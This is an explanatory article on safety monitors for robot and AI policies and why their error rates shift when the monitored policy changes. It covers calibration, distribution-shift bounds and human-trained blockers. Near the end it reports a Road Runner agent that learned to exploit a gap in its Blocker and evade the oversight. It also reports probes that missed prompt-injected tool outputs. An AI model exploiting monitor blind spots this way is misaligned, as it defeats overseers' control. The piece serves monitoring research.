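# Monitors trained on one policy and used to oversee a different, stronger one

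## What changes when a monitor watches a policy it was not trained on

In robotics and machine learning, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. A person steering a robot arm by remote control and a neural network that turns camera images into arm movements both follow policies. A monitor is a separate system that runs alongside the policy, scores each state, action or output, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers use monitors to halt a robot before it drops something, or to send a language model's suspect output to a human reviewer.

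Developers usually train a monitor on recorded behaviour, and often the only recordings available come from a different agent, such as a human expert or an early version of the system. The agent in the recordings follows the source policy, and the agent the monitor later watches follows the overseen policy. The overseen policy is stronger if it performs better than the source policy or can reach states and use strategies that the source could not. Researchers disagree about how far to trust a monitor on a policy it was not trained on. Some treat any departure from expert behaviour as a usable alarm, and others expect rules about danger learned from people to apply to other agents too. Others want developers to retrain the monitor on the policy it watches, while more hopeful researchers expect weak supervisors to be able to oversee systems more capable than themselves.

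### A warehouse robot and its two errors

Suppose warehouse operators steer a robot arm by remote control to move boxes from a shelf to a conveyor belt. Engineers record several thousand of these lifts and train a monitor on the recordings. The company then replaces the operators with a policy that learned the job by reinforcement learning, trying actions and coming to favour those that earned a reward. The company keeps the same monitor, even though the new policy moves faster than the operators did, sometimes takes two boxes at once, and reaches behind the front row.

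The monitor can now raise an alarm in a safe episode or stay silent in one that ends with a crushed box or an injured worker. The false alarm rate is the share of safe episodes that set off the alarm, and the miss rate is the share of hazardous episodes that do not. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse, so either rate means little without the other.

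Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, used a common method to set thresholds for robot-arm monitors. Agia collected successful episodes of a trained policy (50 for each simulated task, ten on a real robot), scored them, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores. If later successes resemble the recorded ones, about one in twenty should set off the alarm, and conformal calibration turns this expectation into a formal guarantee. The method uses no failures, so it does not control the share of failures the monitor misses.

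A false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per episode or per frame. Agia counts whole episodes, so a single alarm at any moment in a successful episode makes that episode a false alarm. Counting frame by frame would give the same monitor a lower rate. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates how large the difference can be. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of individual safe moments, it will flag 22.6% of safe episodes that contain five independent chances to alarm, 40.1% of those with ten, and 64.2% of those with twenty. If the chances are not independent, the figure for ten can be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

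### Familiar or new, safe or hazardous

If a monitor flags whatever looks new, its result depends on whether the overseen policy's behaviour resembles the monitor's training data and whether that behaviour is hazardous. The monitor catches hazardous behaviour that looks new but misses hazardous behaviour that looks familiar, and it raises false alarms when harmless behaviour looks new.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
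|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Silence, correctly (an ordinary lift) | Silence, a miss (an ordinary lift of a box with a torn base) |
| New | False alarm (two boxes in one clean grip) | Alarm, correctly (a fast swing across a walkway) |

A monitor that learned to recognise danger from labelled examples may make few errors on familiar behaviour, but its training gives it little basis for judging new behaviour, so it can both raise false alarms and miss real hazards. For example, if the operators only had slow collisions to train it on, the monitor may give a low danger score to a fast swing across the walkway.

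In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) draw this distinction between new inputs and inputs the network gets wrong for image classifiers, where the hazard is a wrong label. They simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejected every image from outside the training distribution and accepted every image from inside it, in 54 combinations of image set and network. Even when the outside images showed classes the network had never learned, the detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median case, because it missed the mistakes on ordinary images. It also raised false alarms, because the network often labelled new images correctly. On one set of pictures brightened by a factor of two, the network still got 80.4% right. The exact share of missed errors depends on the mix of ordinary and new images in the test, so that figure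 does not carry over to robots, but a robot's monitor can likewise miss errors in familiar situations and raise false alarms in new ones that the robot handles well.

One of Agia's robot monitors has a comparable blind spot. It scores how much the policy's planned actions change from one moment to the next, on the theory that an erratic robot is about to fail. It caught 44% of failed episodes in tests built around failures where the robot stalled or steadily pursued the wrong course, because steady behaviour scores as normal.

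Guérin and colleagues define the ideal monitor by the mistakes of one particular model, and a model with different weights will probably make different mistakes. In the warehouse, the operators may have dropped any box they swung at a certain speed, while the new policy holds on to it, so the same state is no longer hazardous. Replacing the policy can therefore move behaviour between the safe and hazardous columns of the table as well as between its rows.

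### Where the unfamiliar cases come from

The most familiar source of shift is a change in surroundings, such as larger boxes in a warehouse or a failed lamp, which can occur without any change of policy. Agia tested one such change on a simulated task in which two robots close a box, keeping the policy fixed and altering the box's dimensions. Three monitors that measured how far the robot's observations lay from those of past successes had raised false alarms in only 2% to 5% of successful episodes with the usual boxes. With the altered boxes, the policy still succeeded 41% of the time, but these monitors raised an alarm in every successful episode. The false alarm rate of the best version of the monitor of changing plans rose only from 6% to 7%.

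A policy can also reach states that the source policy never visited. This may happen through small errors, each of which takes the robot slightly further from its training data. Training may also encourage it deliberately. *Venture* (2026) describes a method for robot policies that adds a reward for reaching states the policy has not seen, because small random variations on old behaviour rarely produce the long new sequence of steps that an unsolved task requires. A monitor trained before such exploration has no examples of the states it reaches.

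A stronger policy may also use new strategies in familiar states. In *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025), a robot policy trained further by reinforcement learning needed 42.17 steps to complete a task, compared with 66.62 for a version that had only imitated demonstrations. When asked to close a drawer, the imitation-only version first located the handle, while the retrained one pushed the drawer shut. Both start from the same state, so a monitor that scores only states can't distinguish them at that point. A monitor that compares actions with the demonstrations may flag the retrained policy's action even though it is an improvement.

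These sources are worth telling apart because each calls for a different repair. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) placed one monitor on the inputs of a simulated taxiing aircraft and another on its outputs. A worn camera should change the images but not the aircraft's deviations from the centreline, while a new airport should change both. The first problem calls for a new sensor and the second for more training data. Their monitors flagged the worn camera after 14.92 samples on average and the new airport after 21.73, with no false alarms in 100 trials. The experiment did not include a new policy, but by the same logic, a change in actions while the states stay familiar would point to a new strategy.

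Most published tests of robot monitors vary the robot's surroundings, as Agia's did, so their error rates are weaker evidence about what happens when the policy changes.

### How far average error can rise

Learning theory gives an upper bound on how much a monitor's error rate can rise when it oversees a different policy. Let P be the distribution of cases under the source policy and Q the distribution under the overseen policy, where a case includes both what the monitor observes and whether the case is hazardous. Let E be the set of cases the monitor gets wrong, whether by a false alarm or a miss. Because the monitor and its threshold stay fixed, E is the same under both policies, and the average error is P(E) under the source policy and Q(E) under the overseen policy.

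The total variation distance between P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any single event, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains it. Since E is one such event, its probability cannot differ by more than that:

Q(E) = P(E) + [Q(E) − P(E)] ≤ P(E) + TV(P, Q)

A monitor with 1% error on the operators can have an average error of at most 31% on a policy at a distance of 0.3 from them. It can reach that maximum. Suppose it misjudges 100 of 10,000 episodes. If 3,000 of the episodes it judged correctly are replaced with 3,000 that it misjudges, it errs on 3,100. If it judges the new episodes correctly, its error stays at 1%, so the bound gives the worst case and not an estimate of the actual error.

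Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved a well-known version of this result in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). Their distance is twice the total variation distance, so their ceiling for the same example is looser, at 61%. Siry, Webster and colleagues recover the tighter form in *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020). They interpret it to mean that the monitor keeps its old error on the cases that the two distributions share and must be assumed to fail on everything else.

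Ben-David and colleagues measure the distance between inputs alone, so their theorem also has a third term for inputs whose correct label differs between the two settings, such as the swing that the operators could not control but the new policy can. Comparing only camera images from the two policies leaves out this term and therefore does not bound the error.

Engineers can rarely put a number on the distance between the two distributions. Ben-David and colleagues note that it cannot be accurately estimated from finite samples for arbitrary distributions, and *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) adds that it tends to be very large. At a distance of 1, the upper bound on the error rate is 100%, which is uninformative.

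Even a trustworthy ceiling on average error would leave open the two rates that an operator cares about. If b is the base rate, the share of all episodes that are hazardous, then

average error = (1 − b) × false alarm rate + b × miss rate

Suppose 10 in 10,000 episodes are hazardous. A monitor that never raises an alarm would miss all of them, a miss rate of 100%, yet its average error would be only 0.1%. A 31% ceiling on average error therefore doesn't limit the miss rate, and it allows the false alarm rate to rise from around 1% to about 31%.

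A monitor can miss hazardous episodes even when the total variation distance between the two policies is small. Suppose the new policy behaves just as the operators did in every safe episode, but all of its hazardous episodes are of a kind the operators never had. The distance is then only 0.001, because hazardous episodes are so rare, yet the monitor may miss every one of them. To bound the miss rate, developers would have to compare hazardous episodes under the source policy with hazardous episodes under the overseen one, but few have many of either.

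### What rare hazards do to an alarm

The base rate also affects how likely an alarm is to indicate a real hazard. Suppose 10 of 10,000 episodes are hazardous. A monitor with a 10% miss rate catches 9 of them, and a 1% false alarm rate produces about 100 false alarms from the 9,990 safe episodes, so about 8% of the 109 alarms indicate real hazards. If the change of policy raises the false alarm rate to 10%, the monitor raises 1,008 alarms to catch the same 9 hazards.

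| Hazardous episodes in 10,000 | False alarm rate per episode | Hazards caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9 | about 100 | about 8% |
| 10 | 10% | 9 | 999 | about 0.9% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.9 on average | about 100 | about 0.9% |

In the last row, the policy is ten times safer than the others and the monitor's two error rates are unchanged. The monitor's alarms are as unreliable as those in the row above. A safer policy can therefore make reviewers lose patience with a monitor that works as well as before, and staff who find nothing in 99 out of 100 alarms may well stop checking them.

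### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. A monitor that guesses gets 50%, and one that ranks every hazardous case above every safe one gets 100%.

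AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. For example, a monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.5 might score safe episodes between 0.1 and 0.4 and hazardous ones between 0.6 and 0.9. If the new policy's speed adds 0.5 to every score, the order is unchanged and AUROC is still 100%, but every safe episode now sets off the alarm. If every score drops by 0.5 instead, the monitor misses every hazard.

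Real monitors show milder versions of this. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, on models answering medical questions. For one model, the probe's AUROC was 73.3% on questions in textbook style and 75.3% on questions in a patient's words. But across models and styles, thresholds tuned on one style failed to transfer to another because the scale of the scores had shifted. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) reports a similar result for a fake-news detector. On unfamiliar topics its AUROC remained high, but at the deployed threshold its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of targets caught, fell from 0.99 to 0.81. Part of that drop occurred because fake articles were rarer in the new material.

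Gao reports the starkest case, using probes on a language-model agent that reads tool outputs containing planted malicious instructions. The agent stayed the same throughout and only its tasks changed. One probe had an AUROC of 92% across individual attempts. At a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 test cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction at least once in ten tries. Two related monitors, with thresholds meant to give false alarms on 10% of cases, gave them on 18.7% and 20.0%. The sample of 38 cases is small, two short of the minimum Gao set in advance, but zero detections is hard to attribute to sample size.

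AUROC can mislead a developer who is choosing between monitors. In an exploratory test on a probe that predicts when a model will refuse a request, Gao retrained the probe to do well only at low false alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 93.4% to 91.8%, but it did better at the threshold meant for 10% false alarms. There, it caught 81.1% of the requests that led to a refusal, up from 77.8%, and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the others, down from 8.7%.

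A high AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists, and Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested whether engineers could find it in advance. They tuned thresholds for 24 monitors of image classifiers, each against nine kinds of threat. Thresholds worked best when the tuning data included examples of the threat the monitor would later face. Adding a broad collection of other threats did not make up for missing those examples, and when the future threat was unknown, tuning on ordinary data alone worked better. For the warehouse, the most useful tuning data would be hazardous episodes produced by the new policy, which do not exist until that policy has been running the arm.

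## The view that departures from expert behaviour are a usable alarm

Some engineers build monitors from successful behaviour alone, so they do not need hazardous episodes. They define this behaviour as normal and flag anything sufficiently different. This is anomaly detection, and engineers call such a monitor one-class.

Proponents start with the premise that it is hard to list everything that can go wrong. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, worked with a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. At every moment it produces images from eight camera views, 52 readings of its own joints and grippers, and 41 motor and gripper commands. They consider it infeasible to define failure explicitly in a space that large. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot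 Policies*, add that engineers often can't cause failures deliberately without endangering the robot and its surroundings.

Successes are much easier to collect than failures. Ward and colleagues had 97 successful recordings of the cable task and nine failures. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that surgeons already steer most surgical robots by hand, so routine operations could supply expert demonstrations as a by-product.

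### How a one-class monitor works

Huang and colleagues' monitor, for example, uses an image encoder to turn each camera frame into a list of numbers and a second network to compress the list. A world model, a network that predicts what the robot will see, then takes in four recent frames and the next four commands. It learns from expert demonstrations which frames normally follow.

In use, the monitor waits for the robot to carry out those four commands, then calculates how improbable the resulting frame is, given the commands and the earlier frames. It repeats this throughout the episode and raises an alarm if any score passes the threshold. The commands matter because the same frame can be normal after one command and abnormal after another. For example, a needle should leave the gripper after a command to open it, but not while the robot is lifting.

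Other one-class monitors follow the same sequence of encoding, scoring and comparing with a threshold. They differ mainly in the score.

### Density, novelty and consistency

A density score estimates how probable an observation is among the recorded successes. FAIL-Detect, a 2025 monitor for robots trained by imitation, computes one using a network that learns to turn random noise into encoded observations through many small steps. Running the network backwards turns a new observation into noise. Familiar observations should land near the centre of the noise distribution and strange ones far from it, so the score is the squared distance from the centre. Huang and colleagues use the same backward calculation but also account for the preceding frames and commands. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that density models can assign high probability to anomalous images, because some of these models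 learn pixel patterns more than meaning.

Random network distillation measures novelty without estimating a probability. Engineers create a target network g with random weights and freeze it. They then train a predictor network f to reproduce its outputs on observations o from successful runs. The score is the size of the difference, ‖f(o) − g(o)‖. Because the predictor was trained only on familiar observations, the difference is usually larger on new ones. Römer and colleagues give both networks the policy's encoding of the camera images, which tends to leave out visual details that don't affect the policy's actions.

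Agia's monitor of changing plans uses actions instead. A policy might plan 16 actions, carry out eight, and plan again, so that two successive plans cover the same eight future moments. Each plan is partly random, so the monitor samples many plans at both times, measures the statistical distance between the two sets where they overlap, and adds up these distances during the episode. The score compares the policy's own successive plans and needs no expert demonstrations.

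Römer and colleagues raise two objections to this score. First, it can jump when a policy commits to one of several good routes, such as passing an obstacle on the left. They prefer to measure the entropy of the sampled plans, which stays low when the plans fall into a few tight groups, even if the groups are far apart, and rises when the plans scatter. Second, they found that a running total detects failures largely because failed episodes last longer. On the task of pushing a T-shaped block, Agia reports a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged) above 90%. Römer and colleagues used recordings from Agia's experiments but added up only recent scores, and got 71%.

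The two studies that tested several scores show that none is best everywhere. The rates below are per episode, and Huang and colleagues' rates come from the robot's wrist camera.

| Score | Römer and colleagues: failures detected / false alarms | Huang and colleagues: failures detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Density of observations | 55% / 16% | 61.9% / 2.5% |
| Random network distillation | 89% / 55% | 42.2% / 2.5% |
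| Consistency of successive plans | 52% / 17% | not tested |
| Entropy of sampled plans | 92% / 44% | 29.4% / 0% |

Much of the variation comes from the thresholds. Huang and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by setting each threshold afterwards, allowing false alarms on 5% of each task's successes. Their own score then detected 96.9% of failures, compared with 73.1% for the density score, 57.8% for random network distillation and 54.1% for plan entropy.

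### A threshold from 19 successes

Huang and colleagues set their thresholds by conformal calibration. For each task, they recorded 19 successful runs that they had not used to train the monitor and took the highest score from each. For a target of at most 5% false alarms, the threshold is the highest of those 19 scores.

Suppose there is a twentieth success. If the 20 runs are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring above the other 19, or less if ties are possible. This holds whatever the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the world model. *ConformalGuard* (2026) uses the same reasoning about ranks to set thresholds for language-model classifiers.

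For n successful runs and a target false alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest maximum, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 19 and α = 0.05, k is 19. With 50 runs, k is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest maximum and the bound is 2 in 51, or 3.9%. With 18 runs, k is again 19, but there is no nineteenth score. The threshold is then infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm.

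The lowest target n runs can support is therefore 1/(n + 1). *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) reports hitting this limit with 82 calibration examples and a 1% target. Ten runs, the number both Agia and Römer and colleagues used on real robots, can't guarantee a rate below 9.1%. Some developers skip the correction for small samples. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes another monitor calibrated on successes, uses the uncorrected percentile and calls the resulting false alarm level approximate.

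Taking one maximum per run also deals with the similarity between neighbouring frames. Ward and colleagues note that whole runs can be exchangeable even though the frames within a run are not.

The 1-in-20 figure is an average over all the sets of 19 runs a developer might have drawn, and any single set may happen to leave out the more unusual runs. If the runs are independent and ties don't occur, the chance that the resulting threshold has a long-run false alarm rate above 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%, and the developer would not know that this had happened.

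The 5% bound covers only false alarms, so a monitor that scored every run at random would satisfy it while missing about 95% of failures. A similar guarantee for detection would require failed runs for calibration, as Agia acknowledges, but the approach is meant to avoid collecting them.

### Which part fails when the policy changes

Scores are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. If 19 scores come from one policy and the twentieth from another, swapping the twentieth with one of the rest generally changes the joint distribution, and the 1-in-20 argument fails. For instance, if the warehouse policy's speed raises every score, all of its successes could exceed the 19 maxima.

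Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, work out which part of the assumption breaks. They write the probability of being in state s, taking action a and seeing outcome y as

P(s, a, y) = d(s) × π(a | s) × K(y | s, a)

Here d(s) is how often the policy visits state s, π(a | s) is how likely it is to choose action a there, and K is the physics that determines what happens next. A new policy changes d and π but not K. The world model can therefore make larger errors on average, even though it is as accurate as before in every situation, if the new policy spends more time where the model predicts badly.

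They tested this on 192 recorded steps of a real robot arm, using a fixed world model whose errors grew with the size of the arm's movements. They set a threshold to contain 90% of the prediction errors, then resampled the recordings so that large movements became more common. The threshold contained 90.2% of the errors without this shift and 55.0% under the strongest version of it. A monitor that raised an alarm at every error above the threshold would have gone from flagging about 10% of steps to flagging about 45%, although neither the robot's physics nor the model had changed.

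Mittal and Gupta's remedy is to weight each calibration score by how much more often the new policy produces that state and action:

w(s, a) = [d_new(s) / d_old(s)] × [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)]

Developers can estimate this ratio by training a classifier to tell the two policies' steps apart, which requires no labels of success or failure. With estimated weights, coverage returned to 90.9%. Weighting reduced precision, because the 500 calibration steps then carried about as much information as 73 equally weighted ones.

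This remedy works only where the old policy had some chance of producing what the new one does. If the operators never lifted two boxes at once, the ratio for a two-box lift has a zero denominator, and reweighting old recordings can't supply the missing examples. Mittal and Gupta's test avoided this problem because it resampled existing steps and never ran a new policy. Their weights also apply only to single steps. Weighting a whole episode requires multiplying the ratios for all its actions, and the estimates can get worse as episodes get longer.

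The usual alternative is to recalibrate. *Black-Box Reliability Certification* recommends fresh data after any update to the agent, and *ConformalGuard* recommends it after any update to the scorer. To get a valid threshold for a robot's alarm, its developers would have to run the new policy until they had enough verified successes.

### A surgical robot with 20 kinds of failure

Huang and colleagues tested their monitor on the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot. In simulation, the policies picked up a needle and placed a ring over a post. On the real robot, they pulled back artificial tissue and inserted a shunt. An operator recorded 250 demonstrations for each simulated task and 100 for each real one. The policy and the monitor's world model both learned from these demonstrations, but the 19 calibration runs for each task came from the trained policy.

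The test set contained 320 failed runs, covering 20 kinds of failure, and 80 successful runs. Using the wrist camera, the monitor detected 95.6% of the failed runs and raised false alarms in two of the successful ones (2.5%), both in the ring task. A detection counted only if the monitor gave a high score at or after the moment the failure began, and the average delay was 0.98 seconds. Across four trainings of the monitor with different random seeds, the average detection rate was 93.4% and the average false alarm rate was 4.7%.

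These results are strong but somewhat overstate the monitor's performance. The researchers induced 230 of the failures, for example by forcing the gripper open or covering the image with simulated blood, and the monitor detected 98.7% of those. It detected 87.8% of the 90 failures that the policy produced on its own, which is the better guide to how the monitor would perform on a robot in use.

The same method with a fixed camera overlooking the workspace raised no false alarms but detected only 46.2% of failures. It missed all 20 cases of an insecure grip on the needle, while the wrist camera caught 18. Both versions had the same 5% guarantee, so the guarantee was no help in choosing between the cameras.

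The choice of score mattered as much as the camera. Ward and colleagues scored how uncertain their world model was about the next frame. In the cable task, this detected 95.1% of failures on average, with false alarms on about 12% of successes. Huang and colleagues adapted the score to their own world model and detected 4.1% of surgical failures from the wrist camera. They argue that uncertainty measures the model's confidence in its forecast, not whether the forecast came true. The cable result also rests on only nine failures and seven successes per test, so it was weak evidence that the score would work elsewhere.

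### Two warnings before an alarm

To avoid flagging harmless novelty, Römer and colleagues' monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only when the observations are unusual, as measured by random network distillation, and the entropy of the policy's planned actions is also high. FIPER sums each score over a short window of recent moments, so a single odd frame has little effect. Requiring both warnings can't produce more false alarms than using either score alone, so the conformal bound on false alarms still holds.

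The FIPER experiments used policies trained by imitation. In simulation, robots sorted blocks into boxes, stacked blocks and pushed a T-shaped object into place. Real robots folded a rope into a pretzel and pushed a chair under a table. The alarm thresholds came from the policy's own successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and ten for each real one. Many test episodes involved altered objects or starting positions. The rates given below are averages over target false alarm rates from 1% to 10%.

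| Task | Test episodes | Failed episodes detected | Successful episodes with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 400 | 75% | 43% |
| Stacking blocks | 800 | 84% | 38% |
| Pushing a T | 300 | 98% | 56% |
| Folding a pretzel | 20 | 100% | 30% |
| Pushing a chair | 20 | 100% | 7% |

Averaged over the five tasks, FIPER detected 92% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successes. If either warning alone had been enough to raise an alarm, it would have detected every failure and raised false alarms in 95% of successes. Römer and colleagues chose the window lengths and the type of threshold based on their performance on these same tasks, so a developer with a new task should expect somewhat worse results.

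The false alarm rate is far above the target partly because the best-performing threshold was not conformal. It treated each moment separately, which allows earlier alarms but gives no guarantee for the whole episode. With the two conformal thresholds Römer and colleagues tried, false alarms fell to 16% and 13% of successes, still above the targets, and detection fell to 72% and 59%. They explain that their proof covers only successes under the original conditions, while many test successes came from altered ones. They also trained the novelty score on the same runs they used for calibration, which breaks the proof's assumptions.

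Whether a 35% false alarm rate is tolerable depends on the job. Römer and colleagues suggest that surgical teams may accept more false alarms to get earlier warnings. In a warehouse, where a misplaced object is seldom dangerous and a person has to check every alarm, they expect a more conservative monitor to be better.

### Whose successes set the threshold

Most of the studies set their thresholds using the policy to be monitored, so these monitors depend less on expert behaviour alone than the idea behind them suggests.

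| Study | Data used to learn the score | Data used to set the threshold | Behaviour watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues, cable task | Human operator | Human operator | Human operator |
| Huang and colleagues | Expert demonstrations | Policy's own successes | Policy that imitates the expert |
| Römer and colleagues | Policy's own successes | Policy's own successes | The same policy |
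| Agia | None (compares the policy with itself) | Policy's own successes | The same policy |

Ward and colleagues' monitor gave raised scores to harmless but rare events even when a human was at the controls throughout. In one episode, the operator tried three times to grab a cable and gave up each time. Such attempts were rare in the training data, and the world model's uncertainty rose even though none of them was a failure.

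Developers have tried to calibrate monitors without using the overseen policy's own successes. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), the conference paper behind Agia's work on monitoring, describes versions of the plan-consistency monitor calibrated on the policy's training demonstrations. These versions flagged successful runs as failures, because the policy made larger prediction errors in states it reached by itself than in those the demonstrators had visited. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports a milder substitution, with thresholds taken from successes on other tasks. The false alarm guarantee then holds only approximately, although scores on successful runs looked similar for familiar and new tasks.

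Huang and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction. Their policy's successful runs had median scores 2.2% to 8.4% lower than the expert's demonstrations, and the scores varied less. A threshold set on the expert would probably have been too high for the policy, causing fewer false alarms but more missed failures. A developer who has only expert recordings therefore can't assume that the resulting alarm will be too sensitive rather than not sensitive enough.

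In both cases the policy had learned by imitating the expert in the recordings. None of these studies calibrated a monitor on one policy and used it on a stronger one. Römer and colleagues leave policies trained by reinforcement learning to future work.

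## The view that danger rules learned from people carry over to other agents

A monitor that learns normal behaviour needs recalibrating whenever the policy changes, because what counts as normal changes too. Some researchers would rather teach a monitor what people forbid. In the warehouse, human operators and a learned policy may move boxes differently, but neither is allowed to swing a load into a worker. If a monitor could learn that rule while people watched one agent, engineers could reuse the monitor for any other agent, including a much faster one.

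*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) makes an early case for a safeguard that treats the agent as a black box. A program sits between the agent and its environment and passes each proposed action to a human adviser, who can allow or block it. Researchers often try several learning algorithms on one problem, and they don't have to rebuild the program for each one because it doesn't depend on the agent's inner workings. But the adviser also cannot tailor advice to the way a particular agent explores or learns.

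In one of their results, the adviser needs an estimate of Q\*(s, a), the total future reward an agent would get by taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Suppose this estimate is never wrong by more than β, and the adviser blocks any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the best estimate in that state. The adviser then never blocks the optimal action, because errors of β in opposite directions can make it look at most 2β worse than another action. Any action it allows is at most 4β worse than the best one, since the rule allows an estimated gap of 2β and errors can add another 2β.

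The proof does not depend on the agent's algorithm or skill, so it applies to beginners and experts alike. But it assumes an accurate estimate in every state, including states no agent has yet reached, and a monitor trained on examples from one agent may not have accurate estimates for all of them.

A prohibition should also remain effective across tasks better than a penalty. Suppose engineers deduct 10 points from the warehouse robot's score for crossing a walkway. The penalty deters the robot when the shortcut is worth 5 points but not when a new job makes it worth 20, while a ban applies in both cases. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same comparison between constraints, which rule out a state whatever the rewards, and penalties, whose effect depends on the rewards.

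### A person blocks an Atari agent

In a small environment, the program can store every blocked action in a table, and the person can leave once the agent has tried each of them. A video game has too many states for a table, so Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, replaced the table with a classifier called the Blocker and tested it on three Atari games.

Two of the researchers acted as overseers, slowing each game down and watching every frame of a new agent's play for about 4.5 hours. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the overseer substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty instead of its usual reward. The researchers had to invent the catastrophes, since nothing in an Atari game does real harm. They chose moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing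 a life on the first level in Road Runner.

They chose only catastrophes that an overseer could avert at the last moment, without any skill at the game. Many real hazards are harder to avert. Abel and colleagues had pointed out that a slow car can brake just before an obstacle, while the overseer of a fast car has to recognise the danger much earlier.

The Blocker is a neural network that takes the screen image and the proposed action, and scores how likely the person would be to block that action. Saunders and colleagues trained it on the recorded decisions. They wanted it to miss almost no dangerous actions, so they favoured a low threshold, even though this blocked some safe actions too, and raised it only as far as the agent needed to learn the game. The Blocker then took over from the person for 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

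Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Under the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The agents were beginners while the person was watching and had improved a great deal by the end, so the Blocker ended up overseeing a stronger policy than the one in its training data.

The Blocker was still needed after the agent had learned to play. The researchers tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them, and the agents never stopped causing them. Even a Pong agent trained under the Blocker kept attempting about one catastrophe per 100 episodes. The rate fell only when the researchers stopped training the agent, which suggests that it kept forgetting what it had learned about avoiding the zone.

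### The Pong Blocker on other agents

Saunders and colleagues trained the Pong Blocker on an agent that used a learning algorithm called A3C. They then used the same Blocker to oversee A3C agents with different network designs and training settings, and an agent that used another algorithm, Double DQN. They also tested it on an A3C agent that had previously learned to seek out the forbidden zone in a version of Pong that rewarded going there. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game.

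This result is what the view predicts, but Pong is a favourable case. Every agent moves the same paddle with the same few actions, and the forbidden zone is a fixed strip of the screen, so a new strategy doesn't change what the danger looks like. The researchers also judged false alarms by whether the agents could still learn the game, which they might have done despite a moderate number of needless blocks. The test therefore shows a miss rate of zero but doesn't establish the false alarm rate.

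### A gap at the top of the screen

In Road Runner, the player earns points by eating birdseed while being chased by a coyote. Agents often learn that dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level, where they score more than on the harder second one. The game therefore rewards deaths that the Blocker is meant to prevent. The Road Runner agent could gain reward from a Blocker mistake at any time, whereas the catastrophe-seeking Pong agent had been rewarded for catastrophes only in its earlier training.

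The agent found a way to get past an early version of the Blocker. Deaths stayed low at first, but after 16 million frames they rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent moving along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The Blocker probably misjudged this position because it looks unlike the others in the game. Saunders and colleagues compare the agent's exploration to a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong. A test that ended at 15 million frames would have shown a few brief spikes in the death rate but no sign of this strategy.

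The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the Blocker's 20,000 frames of training data, then retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. This was about 98% lower than the rate of 0.005 without oversight, but the agent still died once every 10,000 frames on average.

The repair consisted of correcting old labels, so the change in the agent's behaviour doesn't fully explain the first Blocker's failure. Human errors in the training data also contributed, and the agent exploited them. For shifts that better labels can't fix, Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further rounds of labelling, an idea that advocates of retraining have made central.

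### Four hours of labels or 110 days

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human time a Blocker costs:

C = t × ρ × N

Here C is the total time, t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, a judgement took 0.8 seconds, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 catastrophic examples were enough. Multiplying these gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

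Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the person had started with an agent that made so few attempts, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching.

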